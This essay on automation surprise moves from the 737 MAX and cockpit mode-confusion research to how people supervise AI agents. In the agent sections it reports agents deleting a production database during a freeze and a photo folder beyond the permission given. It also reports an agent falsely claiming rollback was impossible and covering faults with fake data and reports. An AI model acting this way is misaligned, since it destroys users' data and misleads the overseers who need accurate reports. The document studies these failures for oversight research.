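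Knowledge of MCAS did not by itself decide whether a crew survived, since the first Lion Air crew survived without knowing about it and the Ethiopian crew died knowing at least something about it. Such knowledge would surely have improved the odds for the crew of flight 610, who spent their last minutes looking for a checklist. None of the crews could have had mode awareness in the usual sense, because the annunciator had no label for MCAS, and the Lion Air crews had never heard of it. After the bulletin, the weak point was directability, because the only reliable way to stop MCAS also disabled the motor that the crew needed to undo its effects.

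### What Boeing assumed about pilots

The NTSB's September 2019 report, *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process and the Effects of Multiple Alerts and Indications on Pilot Performance*, examined how Boeing had assessed the danger of MCAS operating by mistake. Following FAA guidance, Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise the unwanted trim, pull back on the column, trim the other way, and use the cutout switches if necessary. Boeing also tested this failure in a simulator by making the stabilizer move as MCAS would.

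Boeing's tests did not simulate the sensor failure that would make MCAS operate by mistake. In the real flights, that failure also set off the stall warning and the alerts for disagreeing speed and altitude, each with its own checklist. The pilots in Boeing's tests faced one clear problem, whereas the Lion Air and Ethiopian crews had to work out which of several problems was urgent. The NTSB found that the crews on all three flights, including the one that landed safely, did not respond as Boeing had assumed.

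The NTSB's seven recommendations asked the FAA to require manufacturers to consider all the alerts that a failure might cause, to develop better methods for testing assumptions about pilots, and to have aircraft show crews which action matters most. The report examined whether a manufacturer may count on pilots to respond quickly and correctly without having tested this under realistic conditions. Boeing's 2004 review of the autothrottle had relied on pilots in much the same way. The report was not an investigation of either crash, and the NTSB did not conclude that the pilots were blameless.

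Boeing assumed, as was usual, that pilots would respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in about four seconds, but it had some evidence against this. A committee of the US House of Representatives reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to one in a simulator in 2012, and had called the result catastrophic.

### The redesign and the law

China grounded the 737 MAX the day after the Ethiopian crash, and the FAA did so on 13 March 2019. The FAA allowed it to fly again in November 2020, with these changes to MCAS:

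- it compares both sensors and switches itself off if they differ by 5.5 degrees or more;
- it operates only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high;
- it cannot move the stabilizer so far that a pilot is unable to hold the nose up with the column alone.

Every aircraft also got a working alert that warned pilots when sensor readings differed. Boeing had meant this alert to be standard, but because of a software error it had worked only on aircraft with an optional display. The FAA required airlines to describe MCAS in their manuals and to train pilots in a simulator before they flew the aircraft again. Boeing had sold the MAX partly on the promise that pilots of older 737s would not need simulator training.

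Most of these changes work even if a pilot has forgotten what MCAS is. Comparing the sensors removes the single fault behind both crashes, as comparing altimeters did on newer 737 autothrottles. The limit on stabilizer movement protects the aircraft if something else goes wrong.

In December 2020 the US Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It requires manufacturers to give the FAA details of any system that can change an aircraft's flight path or airspeed without a command from the crew, including how the system can fail. It also requires safety assessments to assume realistic pilot response times. The act gave the FAA more control over the company employees who do certification work on the agency's behalf. It also barred the FAA from certifying new airliners after December 2022 unless they had a modern system for ranking alerts by urgency.

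Boeing had not finished certifying two versions of the MAX by that deadline. Congress exempted them, but in return required Boeing to add another source of angle-of-attack data and a way for pilots to silence a false stall warning. Boeing also had to fit both to MAX aircraft already in service. A crew in the same position as Ethiopian 302's crew could then at least stop the column shaking while they dealt with the trim.

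The missing manual entry also led to a criminal case. In January 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, and agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, most of it compensation to airlines. A jury acquitted one of the two pilots in 2022, and prosecutors never charged the other. The Justice Department later accused Boeing of breaking the agreement, but then made a new one. In November 2025 a judge dismissed the charge against Boeing at the department's request.

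## Trials of better displays and training

A new label, cue or course can only work through the pilots, so researchers have to measure what pilots notice or understand with it and without it. The redesigned MCAS, by contrast, compares two sensors even if the pilots forget that the system exists. The labels now in service leave plenty of room for improvement. In a 1995 simulator experiment that Rosenkrans describes, researchers triggered uncommanded changes of vertical mode, and the annunciator showed each change normally. Eleven of the 12 pilots still strayed significantly from their intended path.

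### Naming the manoeuvre

The MD-11, a three-engined airliner, has an annunciator that leaves a lot for the pilot to work out. Feary, McCrobie and colleagues (1998), in *Aiding Vertical Guidance Understanding*, report that its version of VNAV uses 289 rules to choose targets and control modes. The annunciator shows only the result. PITCH means that the nose controls speed, and IDLE means that the engines are at idle. That pair of labels appears during more than three different behaviours, including these two:

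| | Late descent | Descent overspeed |
|---|---|---|
| Why it happens | The aircraft had to stay high past its planned descent point | The computed path is too steep to hold the planned speed |
| What the system does | Speeds up to get back to the path quickly | Holds the planned speed and waits for the path to flatten out |
| Existing annunciator | 355 PITCH, IDLE 14000 | 340 PITCH, IDLE 14000 |
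| New annunciator | 355, LATE DESCENT 14000 | 340, DESCENT OVERSPEED 14000 |

On the existing display, only the target speed differs. A pilot who doesn't know the rules may wonder why the aircraft is accelerating, and may not realise that an aircraft in a late descent is more likely to miss the next altitude restriction. The new annunciator shows the name of the manoeuvre instead of the controls that carry it out.

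Feary and colleagues tested it with 27 MD-11 pilots, who flew from Portland to Seattle in a simulator. One group used the existing annunciator. A second group also used it, but had spent up to two hours the night before on a computer course about vertical guidance. The third group took the same course and flew with the new annunciator. The experimenters stopped the simulator eight times to ask what the aircraft was doing and what it would do next. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

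| Task | New annunciator and course | Course only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the next annunciator display | 91 | 86 | 79 |
| Describe the current situation | 80 | 70 | 65 |
| Describe the next situation | 83 | 77 | 79 |
| Identify the next altitude target | 96 | 79 | 64 |

The pilots with the new annunciator did best on every task, although they had the least experience, averaging 604 hours on the MD-11 compared with 1,672 in the group with neither aid. They predicted the next display significantly better than both other groups, but on the written questions they did significantly better only than the group with neither aid.

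The design of the test probably explains some of this lead. Pilots with the new annunciator had to predict one plain-English label, while the others had to predict two technical ones, and the written questions used the new display's own names for the manoeuvres. Feary and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They affect the altitude question less because it asked where the target came from.

The course alone made no significant difference. Feary and colleagues write that the trained pilots did better than the untrained ones on every measure, but their figures show the trained pilots scoring two points lower on the next situation. The trial had so few pilots that it could easily have missed a moderate benefit. It also can't show that pilots need both the course and the display, because no group had the display without the course.

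### Drawing the next few minutes

Pilots often want to know whether the aircraft will meet the next restriction, which no mode label shows. Suppose a controller tells a crew to slow to 250 knots just as they start to descend. The aircraft descends less steeply while it slows, so it ends up above the planned path and appears certain to cross the next waypoint too high. Pilots almost always respond with the speedbrakes, according to *Increasing Pilot's Understanding of Future Automation State*, by Etherington, Kramer and colleagues. In the paper's example the speedbrakes are unnecessary, because the aircraft descends more steeply once it has slowed and rejoins the planned path at the waypoint.

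NASA's trajectory predictor adds a green line to the map and to a side view of the flight, showing where the aircraft will go over the next five minutes with its present settings. Circles on the line show where a mode will change and what the new mode will be. Ten airline crews flew with the predictor in a simulator whose displays were modelled on the Boeing 787's. They reported no extra workload and rated the predictor's acceptability close to the top of a seven-point scale.

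That shows pilots like the predictor, but not that it makes surprises less frequent, because the researchers relied mainly on pilots' ratings and included no failures or traps to test for surprises.

In *Plan B for Eliminating Mode Confusion*, Mumaw (2021) proposed an "interpreter" display, an extra screen that airlines could add to existing cockpits. It uses simple graphics to show what the automation is doing and what it will do next, the first and last of Wiener's three questions. The pilot must still work out the second, why the automation is doing it. Mumaw also took part in the NASA trial reported in Etherington, Kramer and colleagues (2020), *Evaluation of onboard system state and path awareness technologies during transport operations*. The trial used guided discussion and pilots' comments to compare a path display called "Automation Does What?" with a 787-like cockpit.

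A smaller change is to mark the number that a mode affects. *Augmented visualization cues on primary flight display* (2019) describes a display that puts a green border around the airspeed, altitude or heading when the relevant mode changes. In an eye-tracking experiment, 20 participants took shorter looks at this display than at the ordinary one and rated it less mentally demanding. The shorter looks suggest that the display is easier to read, but someone who reads it easily may still not know what the mode will do at the next waypoint.

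### Cues that pilots don't have to read

A text label works only if the pilot looks straight at it. Peripheral vision is poor for reading but good for detecting movement and changes in brightness, and a pilot can feel a vibration while looking anywhere. Sarter's *Multimodal Communication In Support of Coordinative Functions in Human-Machine Teams* reviews two trials that used peripheral vision and touch to signal uncommanded mode changes. In both, instructor pilots flew a desktop simulator of a glass-cockpit aircraft.

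Sklar and Sarter (1999) tested a small vibrating device worn on the wrist. They divided 21 flight instructors into three equal groups, which received visual cues, vibration, or both. *Vibrations May Deliver Crucial Information To Pilots* (Ohio State University, 2000) reports that pilots with visual cues alone noticed 83% of the changes, while the other two groups noticed nearly all of them. Pilots wearing the device responded about a second sooner to most events, and in one case they took about two seconds instead of five.

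Nikolic and Sarter (2001) compared the ordinary annunciator with a more conspicuous version and with a coloured strip along the bottom of both monitors. Pilots detected more changes with either new display but still missed many. In a follow-up experiment, detection fell when the cue appeared against a moving background of similar colours, which modern flight displays usually have. Neither the visual cues nor the vibration made pilots worse at flying the path or noticing other traffic.

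The 83% detection rate for ordinary visual cues is high, given that pilots in the 747-400 experiment often failed to look at new labels. One likely reason is that the experimenters had asked the instructors to detect mode changes. Airline pilots on a long flight don't get that instruction, so they would probably notice fewer changes from labels. They might also notice fewer from vibration, since people can learn to ignore a signal that is nearly always harmless.

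Sound is another option. In 1986 the psychologist Andrew Monk cut mode errors on a computer by a third by adding a keystroke sound that depended on the mode. But pilots already listen to the radio, each other and a range of alarms, while they receive few signals through touch. Pilots sometimes missed vibrations, though, when the arm wearing the device was busy, and the aircraft's own shaking might mask them.

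A pilot can learn from these cues that something has changed, but very little about what. In Sklar and Sarter's trial, a vibration on the inner wrist meant one kind of change and a vibration on the outer wrist meant another, and pilots confused the two in seven of 168 cases. With the visual cues, which used different colours, they made this mistake in one of 576 cases. These error rates are low, but the pilots had only two kinds of change to tell apart, and an airliner may have about 25 modes.

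A vibration might well have helped Palmer's captain, who had ten seconds to notice an empty window. It would have been much less help to the 747-400 pilots who looked at VNAV ALT and did nothing, because it would only have drawn their attention to a label they had already seen.

### Teaching how the modes work

Pilots have long said that their courses don't cover this well enough. Before their trial, Feary and colleagues surveyed 203 MD-11 pilots, and only 23% thought they needed no further training in interpreting the annunciator. Airline courses tended to have pilots learn one recipe for each task by rote. Edwin Hutchins, a cognitive scientist who studied airline crews, argued that teaching the ideas behind the automation should take less time, because people remember facts better when they fit together.

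Feary and colleagues tested a version of this idea with a short computer course and found no clear gain. Participants took the course alone on a laptop, so the result is weak evidence against a longer course with practice in a simulator. Sarter and Woods's work on inert knowledge gives a reason to expect practice to matter.

Changing procedures costs less than changing courses. In 1998 a committee of the US airlines' trade association advised pilots to check the annunciator deliberately and regularly, not just after selecting a mode, because many modes change without pilot action. Flight Safety Foundation's guidance for approaches and landings, which Rosenkrans also describes, tells crews to call out every mode change. The evidence that callouts work is weak. The crews that Björklund and colleagues observed rarely made them properly, and no comparison group flew without the rule, so the experiment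 can't show whether proper callouts prevent errors.

In the experiment Zaal describes, NASA tried a more ambitious course with 19 first officers who had joined their airline within the previous five years. Each pilot flew two simulated arrivals, took an hour of individual training, then flew two more arrivals with similar problems. The training presented monitoring as sensemaking, in which a pilot keeps a working picture of the aircraft's situation, asks what could go wrong with it, and looks for the answers.

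The captain, who was working with the researchers, relied heavily on the first officer's prompts and made scripted mistakes, such as calling for flaps at too high a speed or selecting the wrong mode. In one test, a controller assigned a lower-than-planned speed at the start of the descent. Unlike in Etherington and colleagues' example, the slower speed made it almost impossible to meet the next altitude restriction. A first officer passed by noticing this and saying so. The two cases start with nearly the same instruction, so a fixed rule about when to use speedbrakes would fail in one of them.

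The researchers varied the order of the arrivals so that one easy pair could not make the training look effective. But no group flew all four arrivals without taking the course, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the training from that of an hour's practice at handling such problems.

Eye tracking showed that successful pilots adapted their scan to each problem, so Zaal questions whether instructors on such a course could specify a fixed pattern of looking and train pilots to follow it. Unexpectedly, pilots spent more time looking at the main flight display with the flight director off (49%) than with it on (41%), though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.056). The experiment doesn't support switching off the flight director to make pilots look around more.

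### What certification asks for

In the United States, a rule known as 14 CFR 25.1302 has since 2013 covered the equipment that airliner crews use from their seats. Europe has had a counterpart, CS 25.1302, since 2007. A manufacturer must show that qualified crews, trained on the equipment, can safely do everything it is meant for. The rule sets these main conditions:

- controls and information must be clear, and accessible in a way that suits the urgency of the task;
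- crews must be able to tell what effect their own actions have had, where safety depends on it;
- the equipment's behaviour must be "predictable and unambiguous", and crews must be able to intervene;
- as far as practicable, the equipment must help crews manage the errors that a designer can reasonably expect.

Together, these conditions require observability and directability. But the rule sets no standard for how many pilots must notice a mode change or how quickly, and no limit on the number of modes. It also requires the equipment to be assessed as trained crews would use it, but the pilots who misunderstood their autothrottles in Sarter and Woods's experiment had passed or nearly finished their training.

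A second rule, 14 CFR 25.1329, covers autopilots, flight directors and autothrottles. Its 2006 revision replaced standards from 1964. Flight Safety Foundation (2006) reported that designers must now "minimize flight crew errors and confusion" about how the system behaves. The system also must not create a hazard when pilots try to override it, as the autopilot did at Nagoya.

The FAA's guidance on this rule is more specific. It suggests a warning when the autopilot has to keep correcting for something such as a fuel imbalance, so that the pilot can take over before the autopilot disconnects. Norman's crew lacked this feedback during their fuel leak. The guidance also recommends drawing attention to a newly active mode for about ten seconds, for example by boxing and flashing its label. The 747-400's green box already did much the same, but pilots still missed many mode changes.

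### Why few of these designs reached airliners

In the 1990s, David Learmount reported that manufacturers would build thousands more aircraft with basically the same cockpit design over the following 15 years or so. He quoted Victor Riley of Honeywell, which makes cockpit electronics, calling for "revolutionary, rather than evolutionary" improvement. A quarter of a century later, Mumaw found that a few redesigns had reduced pilots' confusion and errors, but that the newest airliners had changed little. He attributed this to manufacturers' economic interest in keeping common type ratings, avoiding certification risks and holding down training costs.

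A type rating qualifies a pilot to fly one type of aircraft. If an old model and a new one share a rating, an airline can move its pilots between them with little extra training, which makes the new model easier to sell. A new annunciator or mode control panel could put the shared rating at risk. The same commercial pressure contributed to Boeing's promise about simulator training for the MAX.

Refitting older aircraft avoids that problem only if an airline refits all of them. Until then, its pilots would switch between two sets of labels, perhaps on the same day, and could easily confuse the two. This is a safety objection as well as a commercial one. Small differences between three versions of the same FMS software were already causing trouble at the airline Sarter and Woods surveyed.

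A new label can require new wiring as well as new software. Feary and colleagues had to add a wire between the flight management computer and the unit that draws the displays to show their label in the simulator, because the label depended on data that the display unit did not normally receive. On an airliner, such a change has to be certified. A joint programme of the US government and airlines looked at mode confusion in 2003. It recommended applying new design guidelines to new aircraft types, but asked for a feasibility study first for existing types.

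One improvement did reach the market in 2003, when Boeing offered a side view of the vertical flight path as an option for new and in-service 737s. It later became an option on the 777, 787 and Airbus A350. The side view adds a picture but keeps the old labels and controls, so pilots can use it without relearning anything. Mumaw's interpreter display takes the same approach. The side view now on offer doesn't show upcoming mode changes, but NASA's trajectory predictor would.

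### Should there be fewer modes?

These displays all explain a complicated system. Boeing researchers Daniel Boorman and Randall Mumaw tried to simplify the system itself and designed one with seven modes instead of about 25. The same modes cover everything from taxiing to landing, and their labels, such as CLIMB or LEFT TURN, describe what the aircraft does. Pilots would no longer have to memorise a separate set of rules for each mode.

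Researchers at NASA and the electronics company Rockwell Collins used mathematical methods to check a simplified model of a regional jet's autopilot. They found hidden modes, pilot inputs that the system ignored, and unintended side effects. Pilots are unlikely to learn all of an autopilot's surprises from a course if its designers need a computer search to find them.

The counterargument is that pilots need the variety of modes. Controllers change speeds, altitudes and routes all the time, and a mode that is ideal for an uninterrupted climb may be useless when a controller wants an immediate turn. The MD-11 pilots' habits reflect this. 98% always or usually used the fully automatic vertical mode in the climb and 91% did so in the descent, but only 31% did during the approach. Arrival procedures have also become more complicated since then, with more altitude and speed restrictions.

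A simpler system doesn't have to do less, though. *Developing a Pilot-Centered Autoflight Interface* (2000) distinguishes functional complexity, roughly how much a system can do, from conceptual complexity, how much its user has to understand. It proposes an interface built on what pilots already know, which should take far less time to learn than the weeks existing systems take. Boorman and Mumaw also designed their seven modes to cover the whole flight.

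Deciding what a simple label can safely leave out is a harder problem. Some MD-11 pilots were uneasy that Feary and colleagues' annunciator no longer showed whether the nose or the engines controlled speed. The San Francisco crash suggests their concern was justified, because a label reading DESCENT would have described that approach accurately even though nothing was holding the speed. Feary and colleagues thought designers could easily put the information back, but each such addition makes the display a little more like the one it was meant to replace.

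*Towards an Improved Pilot-Vehicle Interface for Highly Automated Aircraft*, by Schutte, Goodrich and Williams, describes NASA's Haptic Flight Control System, which goes further than the Boeing design. The pilot gives nearly every command through the stick and throttle. To follow a route segment, the pilot points the aircraft at it and pulls a trigger, and the automation holds that segment until it ends. The pilot then has to steer toward the next one. The system is deliberately unable to fly a whole programmed route by itself, because regular involvement should keep the pilot aware of what the automation is doing.

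Schutte and colleagues tested a simplified version against full automation and manual flight, using 24 private pilots with at most 300 flight hours. When the automation failed without warning, pilots took an average of 26 seconds to notice with the new system and 117 seconds with full automation. The comparison rests on only 16 flights, and the times with full automation varied greatly. The new system also gave pilots an obvious clue when they tried to re-engage the automation after a turn, whereas with full automation the aircraft kept circling.

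The new system showed no clear advantage on several other measures. Pilots using it correctly answered 67% of questions about the flight, compared with 62% under full automation, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They did not do significantly better on two side tasks than pilots flying manually, although they reported less mental effort. Fifteen of the 24 pilots liked the new system best for flying, six preferred full automation and three preferred manual control.

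In exchange for these gains, an airline's crews would lose the ability to programme a route and leave the aircraft to fly it. Some airlines have found an easier way to reduce the number of modes pilots use, by forbidding certain ones. But the forbidden modes are still in the system, and an aircraft can still enter one through an uncommanded change or a slip of the hand.

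## What people miss when they supervise AI agents: incident records and user studies

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools and takes many steps toward a goal with limited human input. For example, someone might ask an agent to add a feature to a large program and come back after it has edited dozens of files and run the tests. That person is supervising an automatic system, as a pilot does, but usually without comparable training. Research on what these supervisors miss is recent, and most of the evidence comes from press reports of failures and interviews.

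### 695 incidents

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, sorted 695 reported incidents by how the interaction between people and the AI system broke down. They searched two public databases, the AIAAIC repository and the AI Incident Database, which together held 3,754 records in June 2026. They looked for the names of 98 agent products, records tagged "agentic", and titles containing "agent" or "bot". Removing duplicates left 950 candidates. They checked these against the linked news reports and dropped 255 that involved no real agent, no actual failure, or no breakdown between the agent and the people around it.

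The search probably missed about a quarter of the qualifying incidents. The researchers checked a random sample of 280 records that the search had left out and found 23 that belonged in the collection. At that rate, the two databases hold about 230 qualifying incidents beyond the 695 collected. All 23 fit the existing categories, however.

Wang and colleagues coded 453 incidents as low autonomy, meaning that the user took part in each contribution the system made. In the other 242, coded as high autonomy, the system took the lead and the user only delegated, approved or observed. Their idea of an agent is broad enough that the low-autonomy group includes a chatbot that invented newspaper articles and a smart speaker that played music at full volume at 2 am, though neither was carrying out a long task. They use these cases as a baseline, to see what the same kind of failure looks like when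 the system does more by itself.

They ended up with 12 types of failure, and an incident could belong to more than one. Besides the four in the table below, the types cover:

- confusion about what role the system has, or where its information comes from;
- too little control over the system, failed attempts to stop it, and damage that nobody can repair;
- behaviour that drifts over time, permissions that outlive their purpose, and users who become dependent on the system.

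### The types closest to automation surprise

| Type of failure | Low autonomy | High autonomy | What changes as autonomy rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited visibility: the user can't tell what the agent is doing, has done or will do next | 19 | 19 | Users lose sight of a whole course of background work instead of one action or setting |
| Undetected failure: nobody notices an error before it affects later actions or people | 114 | 38 | The agent builds further steps on the error instead of handing over one wrong output |
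| Boundary violation: the agent goes beyond what the user understood they had delegated | 170 | 91 | The agent takes unrequested actions in other applications or toward other people |
| No timely intervention: the failure is visible, but there is no real chance to stop it before it takes effect | 6 | 54 | The agent finishes a series of actions before anyone can react |

A boundary violation can be small, as when a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs in his neighbourhood and it bought a dozen for about $31. Undetected failures can spread much further. An agent made by the company Lovable wrote a login check with its logic reversed, so it let in the people it should have blocked. More than 170 applications were released with the flaw, and one exposed 18,697 user records.

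In some incidents, closer attention would hardly have helped. An agent in the programming tool Cursor was doing a routine task for the company PocketOS when it took roughly nine seconds to delete the live database and all the backups stored with it. It used an access key issued for managing web addresses that also allowed deletions.

Wang and colleagues warn that their counts cover publicly documented failures and don't measure how often each kind happens, so they draw no conclusions from differences between the counts. The databases probably overrepresent severe outcomes, consumer products and English-language stories. They rarely include failures that nobody noticed, so even the 152 failures classed as "undetected" were eventually detected by someone. The count for limited visibility may be low partly because news reports seldom describe what was on the user's screen.

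The sharpest contrast in the table, 6 against 54, also follows partly from the definitions, because a user who takes part in every step will usually have a chance to object before the next one. The incidents span 2016 to 2026, and most of the high-autonomy ones are from the later years, so the comparison is also between older and newer systems.

From these cases, Wang and colleagues conclude that what a user can see, stop and undo depends on the agent's setup as well as the AI model inside it. This is plausible, and the PocketOS access key is a good example. But testing it would require comparing the same model on the same task under different setups. The collection has no such comparisons, and Wang and colleagues recommend running them.

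### A database deleted during a freeze

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app with an agent from Replit. He described what he wanted in ordinary language and the agent wrote the software, a practice known as vibe coding. After more than 100 hours, the agent deleted the live database, even though Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes. The database held records on 1,206 executives and nearly 1,200 companies.

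His account, published by SaaStr, and the posts quoted in The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) show where his picture of the system was wrong.

| What Lemkin believed | What was the case | What he had to go on |
|---|---|---|
| The preview version and the live app had separate databases | They shared one, and the agent could change it | His own assumption |
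| The freeze would stop the agent from making changes | The agent could still run commands | An instruction he had given repeatedly |
| After the deletion, the data could not be recovered | Replit's rollback function restored it | A message from the agent |

At the time, Replit used the same database for development and live data, according to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*. A mistake made while developing the app could therefore destroy real data. Lemkin wrote that he had never imagined the two databases would be the same.

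Lemkin was probably less sure that the freeze would hold, since he gave the warning eleven times in capital letters. One version, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*, was "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission". After the agent broke another freeze on 20 July, he concluded that apps like Replit had no way to enforce one. His main difficulty here was a lack of control, which is how Wang and colleagues classify it.

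The third belief came from the agent, which wrote that a rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed every version of the database. The Stack pointed out that, according to Replit's own documentation, a rollback also reverses database changes. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, explained that the agent "didn't have access to the proper internal docs", according to TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*. The agent's message was false, whereas the mode labels that misled the crews at San Francisco and Amsterdam were accurate.

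Lemkin had good reason to distrust the message about the rollback, because he had complained the day before that the agent was covering up faults with fake data and fake reports. He still believed it for a time, though he later told Fortune (2025) that he would now challenge such a statement.

It is less clear why the agent deleted the database. When Lemkin questioned it, it replied that it had "panicked" after database queries came back empty, and SaaStr's account and several news reports repeat this. But the agent gave this explanation afterwards, and in one of his questions Lemkin accused it of deleting everything without permission. It was also wrong about the rollback, so its explanation is weak evidence of what led to the deletion. SaaStr's account doesn't describe what was on the screen while the commands ran, and one of Lemkin's posts suggests he may have discovered the loss only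 when he returned to the project.

Masad confirmed the deletion and called it "unacceptable". Replit began automatically separating development databases from live ones, and started work on a mode for planning with the agent without letting it change anything. SaaStr welcomed both changes but doubted that the planning mode would enforce a freeze.

### A folder that wasn't empty

In February 2026 the venture capitalist Nick Davidov asked Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent that can read and edit files on a user's computer, to organise his wife's desktop. According to his post, quoted by dev.ua, it asked for permission to delete temporary Office files and he agreed. He therefore expected it to delete only those files and tidy the rest.

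While reorganising photos, the agent ran a script that deleted a folder of pictures going back 15 years. NDTV's *I Nearly Had A Heart Attack* reports that more than 15,000 were deleted. The script used a terminal command that bypasses the Trash, so Davidov didn't find the photos when he looked there. Apple support directed him to an iCloud feature that keeps deleted files for 30 days, and he used it to recover the photos.

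Davidov learned of the deletion from the agent. Landymore's *Blundering Husband Asks Claude AI to "Organize" Wife's PC* quotes the agent's message from a screenshot. The agent reported a mistake and explained that the script had run the command on what it treated as a separate, empty folder.

Wang and colleagues cite this as an example of limited visibility, writing that the user could not see which files the agent was removing. That goes further than the news reports, since neither NDTV nor Landymore describes what Davidov could see while the script ran. On an undated page, Anthropic tells Cowork users that they will see progress updates and a summary of what changed, but the page may describe a later version.

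More updates might not have saved the photos. If the message is right about the cause, the agent would have relied on the same mistaken assumption in an update and reported that it was removing an empty folder, so Davidov would have had no reason to object. He would have needed to see what was in the folder to catch the mistake. His earlier permission didn't protect the photos either, because it covered temporary Office files and the photos disappeared in a different step.

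Each story depends heavily on one person's posts. Masad's statement supports Lemkin's account, at least on the main facts. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1441* dates Davidov's case to 7 February, describes the events as alleged, and lists NDTV's article as its only report.

### How developers watch their agents

Incident records contain only cases that went wrong. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) instead asked people about their ordinary work. They interviewed 17 software developers for about an hour each in July and August 2025. Twelve used agents daily, and 12 worked at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked.

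The developers oversaw their agents in four ways:

- They set limits in advance, for example by listing things the agent must never delete.
- They drew up plans with the agent and broke large tasks into small ones.
- They watched it work and stepped in if necessary.
- They reviewed the results afterwards.

They talked most about the last of these and rarely did the third. Most never tried to read the agent's reasoning as it worked, and those who did only skimmed it. Some relied on indirect signs of trouble, such as an unusually long run. One had found that after 30 minutes to an hour, an agent "starts doing random things". Correcting an agent partway through didn't work well, and another developer had to stop the agent, rewrite the instructions and start again.

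Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest that the developers could skip live monitoring because they gave agents small tasks, which finished quickly and were easy to check. If so, skipping it is a sensible use of attention, but only for small tasks. The researchers warn that on long or complex tasks, a quick scan misses subtle errors.

Developers also had trouble reviewing the finished work, because there was a lot of code and it was hard to follow when they had not written it themselves. One spent "quite a bit of time" working out how to change a font size. Whenever the agent fixed a fault, it might also have changed something elsewhere, so the developers felt they had to read everything again. Some still read every line of important code, though one was content to let the agent "just run wild" on prototypes.

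To cope, developers took shortcuts. If the agent's plan looked good, they assumed that the agent had followed it and that the work was good. They also treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct.

An agent can depart from its plan, but the plan is still tempting to check because it is short and the developer has usually helped to write it. At least one developer had learned "as a hard lesson" that an agent may make an important technical decision and then, hours later, make a different one that conflicts with it. Yet Dhanorkar and colleagues list the same developer among the five who relied on plans during review.

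The interviews show that experienced developers take these shortcuts, but they don't show how many errors the developers miss as a result. Nobody compared the plans with what the agents did. The sample is small and mostly from one company, though the five developers from elsewhere described similar experiences. Dhanorkar and colleagues chose heavy users who understood the technology, and they expect less experienced people to have more trouble. Lemkin's experience with Replit is consistent with that expectation.

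### Approving without reading

Many agents ask for permission before they take certain actions. Users who approve many requests in a row may stop paying close attention to them, an effect known as approval fatigue. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) treats this as an established problem but cites thin support: an Anthropic post about a safer way to skip permission requests, a working paper on traps for AI agents, a website with no named author, and a 2013 study of boredom in people supervising several unmanned vehicles.

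The effect is plausible, but a high approval rate alone wouldn't prove it, because a careful user would also approve nearly all of an agent's requests if nearly all were harmless. A more informative test, which Mitchell and colleagues suggest, would be to plant known errors in an agent's work and count how many the user catches, much as airports test baggage screeners with false threats on their X-ray screens. They also suggest checking whether people spend less and less time on each review while approving just as often, although a user who has learned to judge requests faster would show the same pattern.

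### Does overseeing agents wear down the overseer?

Approval fatigue is one part of Mitchell and colleagues' argument that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent's user has to pursue a goal and supervise the agent at the same time. The agent produces plans, reasoning and actions faster than anyone can read them, so the user falls back on quick judgments. The user also gets less practice at the work itself, and so has less of the knowledge needed to spot a mistake. As the agent becomes more capable, its overseer becomes less prepared for the rare occasion when it fails. Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in industrial automation in 1983 and called it an irony of automation.

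The last step in the argument is a feedback loop. Developers often train AI models on people's reactions to them. If tired overseers approve whatever reads smoothly, and developers count those approvals as successes, training will favour confident summaries and plans that look simple. That will make mistakes even harder for the next overseers to see.

This is a position paper, and Mitchell and colleagues took no measurements of their own. The table separates the evidence they cite about AI from what they infer.

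| Step in the argument | Evidence from people using AI | What they infer |
|---|---|---|
| Overseers take shortcuts | Interviews with developers, including those by Dhanorkar and colleagues | More errors will get through as agents do more |
| Using AI weakens skills | Studies of doctors and essay writers, among others | The same happens to people who oversee agents |
| Overseers lose track and can't take over | Users' own reports of boredom and wandering attention | Findings from older automation, such as Bainbridge's, carry over to agents |
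| Poor oversight makes later systems harder to oversee | Users prefer AI models that flatter them | Training on careless approvals would have a similar effect |

The first step has the most direct support, though that support is less independent than it looks because Passi is an author of both papers. The second step has weaker support. The essay study found reduced brain connectivity in people writing with an AI model's help, but it did not test whether they could catch an agent's mistakes. The study of doctors examined what happened to endoscopists' skills after they had worked with AI. Both groups used AI to help with a task, and neither supervised an agent through a long series of actions.

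This kind of evidence fits the claim that people lose skills when they hand work over better than the claim that supervising is itself harmful. Someone who oversees an agent but still does the same work by hand every week might lose very little skill, and Mitchell and colleagues recommend this kind of practice. To test whether supervising is itself harmful, researchers would have to follow the same overseers for months and compare how many errors they catch at the start and at the end. Mitchell and colleagues describe no study that has done this.

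A fatal car crash in Wang and colleagues' collection partly matches what Mitchell and colleagues predict. The driver of a Tesla had used its Autopilot system regularly for months and posted videos praising it. On his last trip, Autopilot was on for 37 minutes, and he had his hands on the wheel for 25 seconds of that time, despite seven visual and six audible warnings. The car drove under a lorry that was crossing the road. He had clearly stopped supervising, but nothing suggests that he had forgotten how to drive. Lost attention and lost ability can lead to the same accident, and Mitchell and colleagues tend not to distinguish between them.

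### Three objections

Mitchell and colleagues answer three opposing views, one of which is that the effects on thinking are modest and people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while keeping track of a plan already in progress, and that agents are improving faster than research on their users. The difference between the tools is real, but it doesn't show that people can't adapt. The developers in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study had already adapted to some extent, by splitting up tasks and doing more of their oversight before the agent started. They had also learned to trust plans too much, so adapting to agents can include picking up bad habits.

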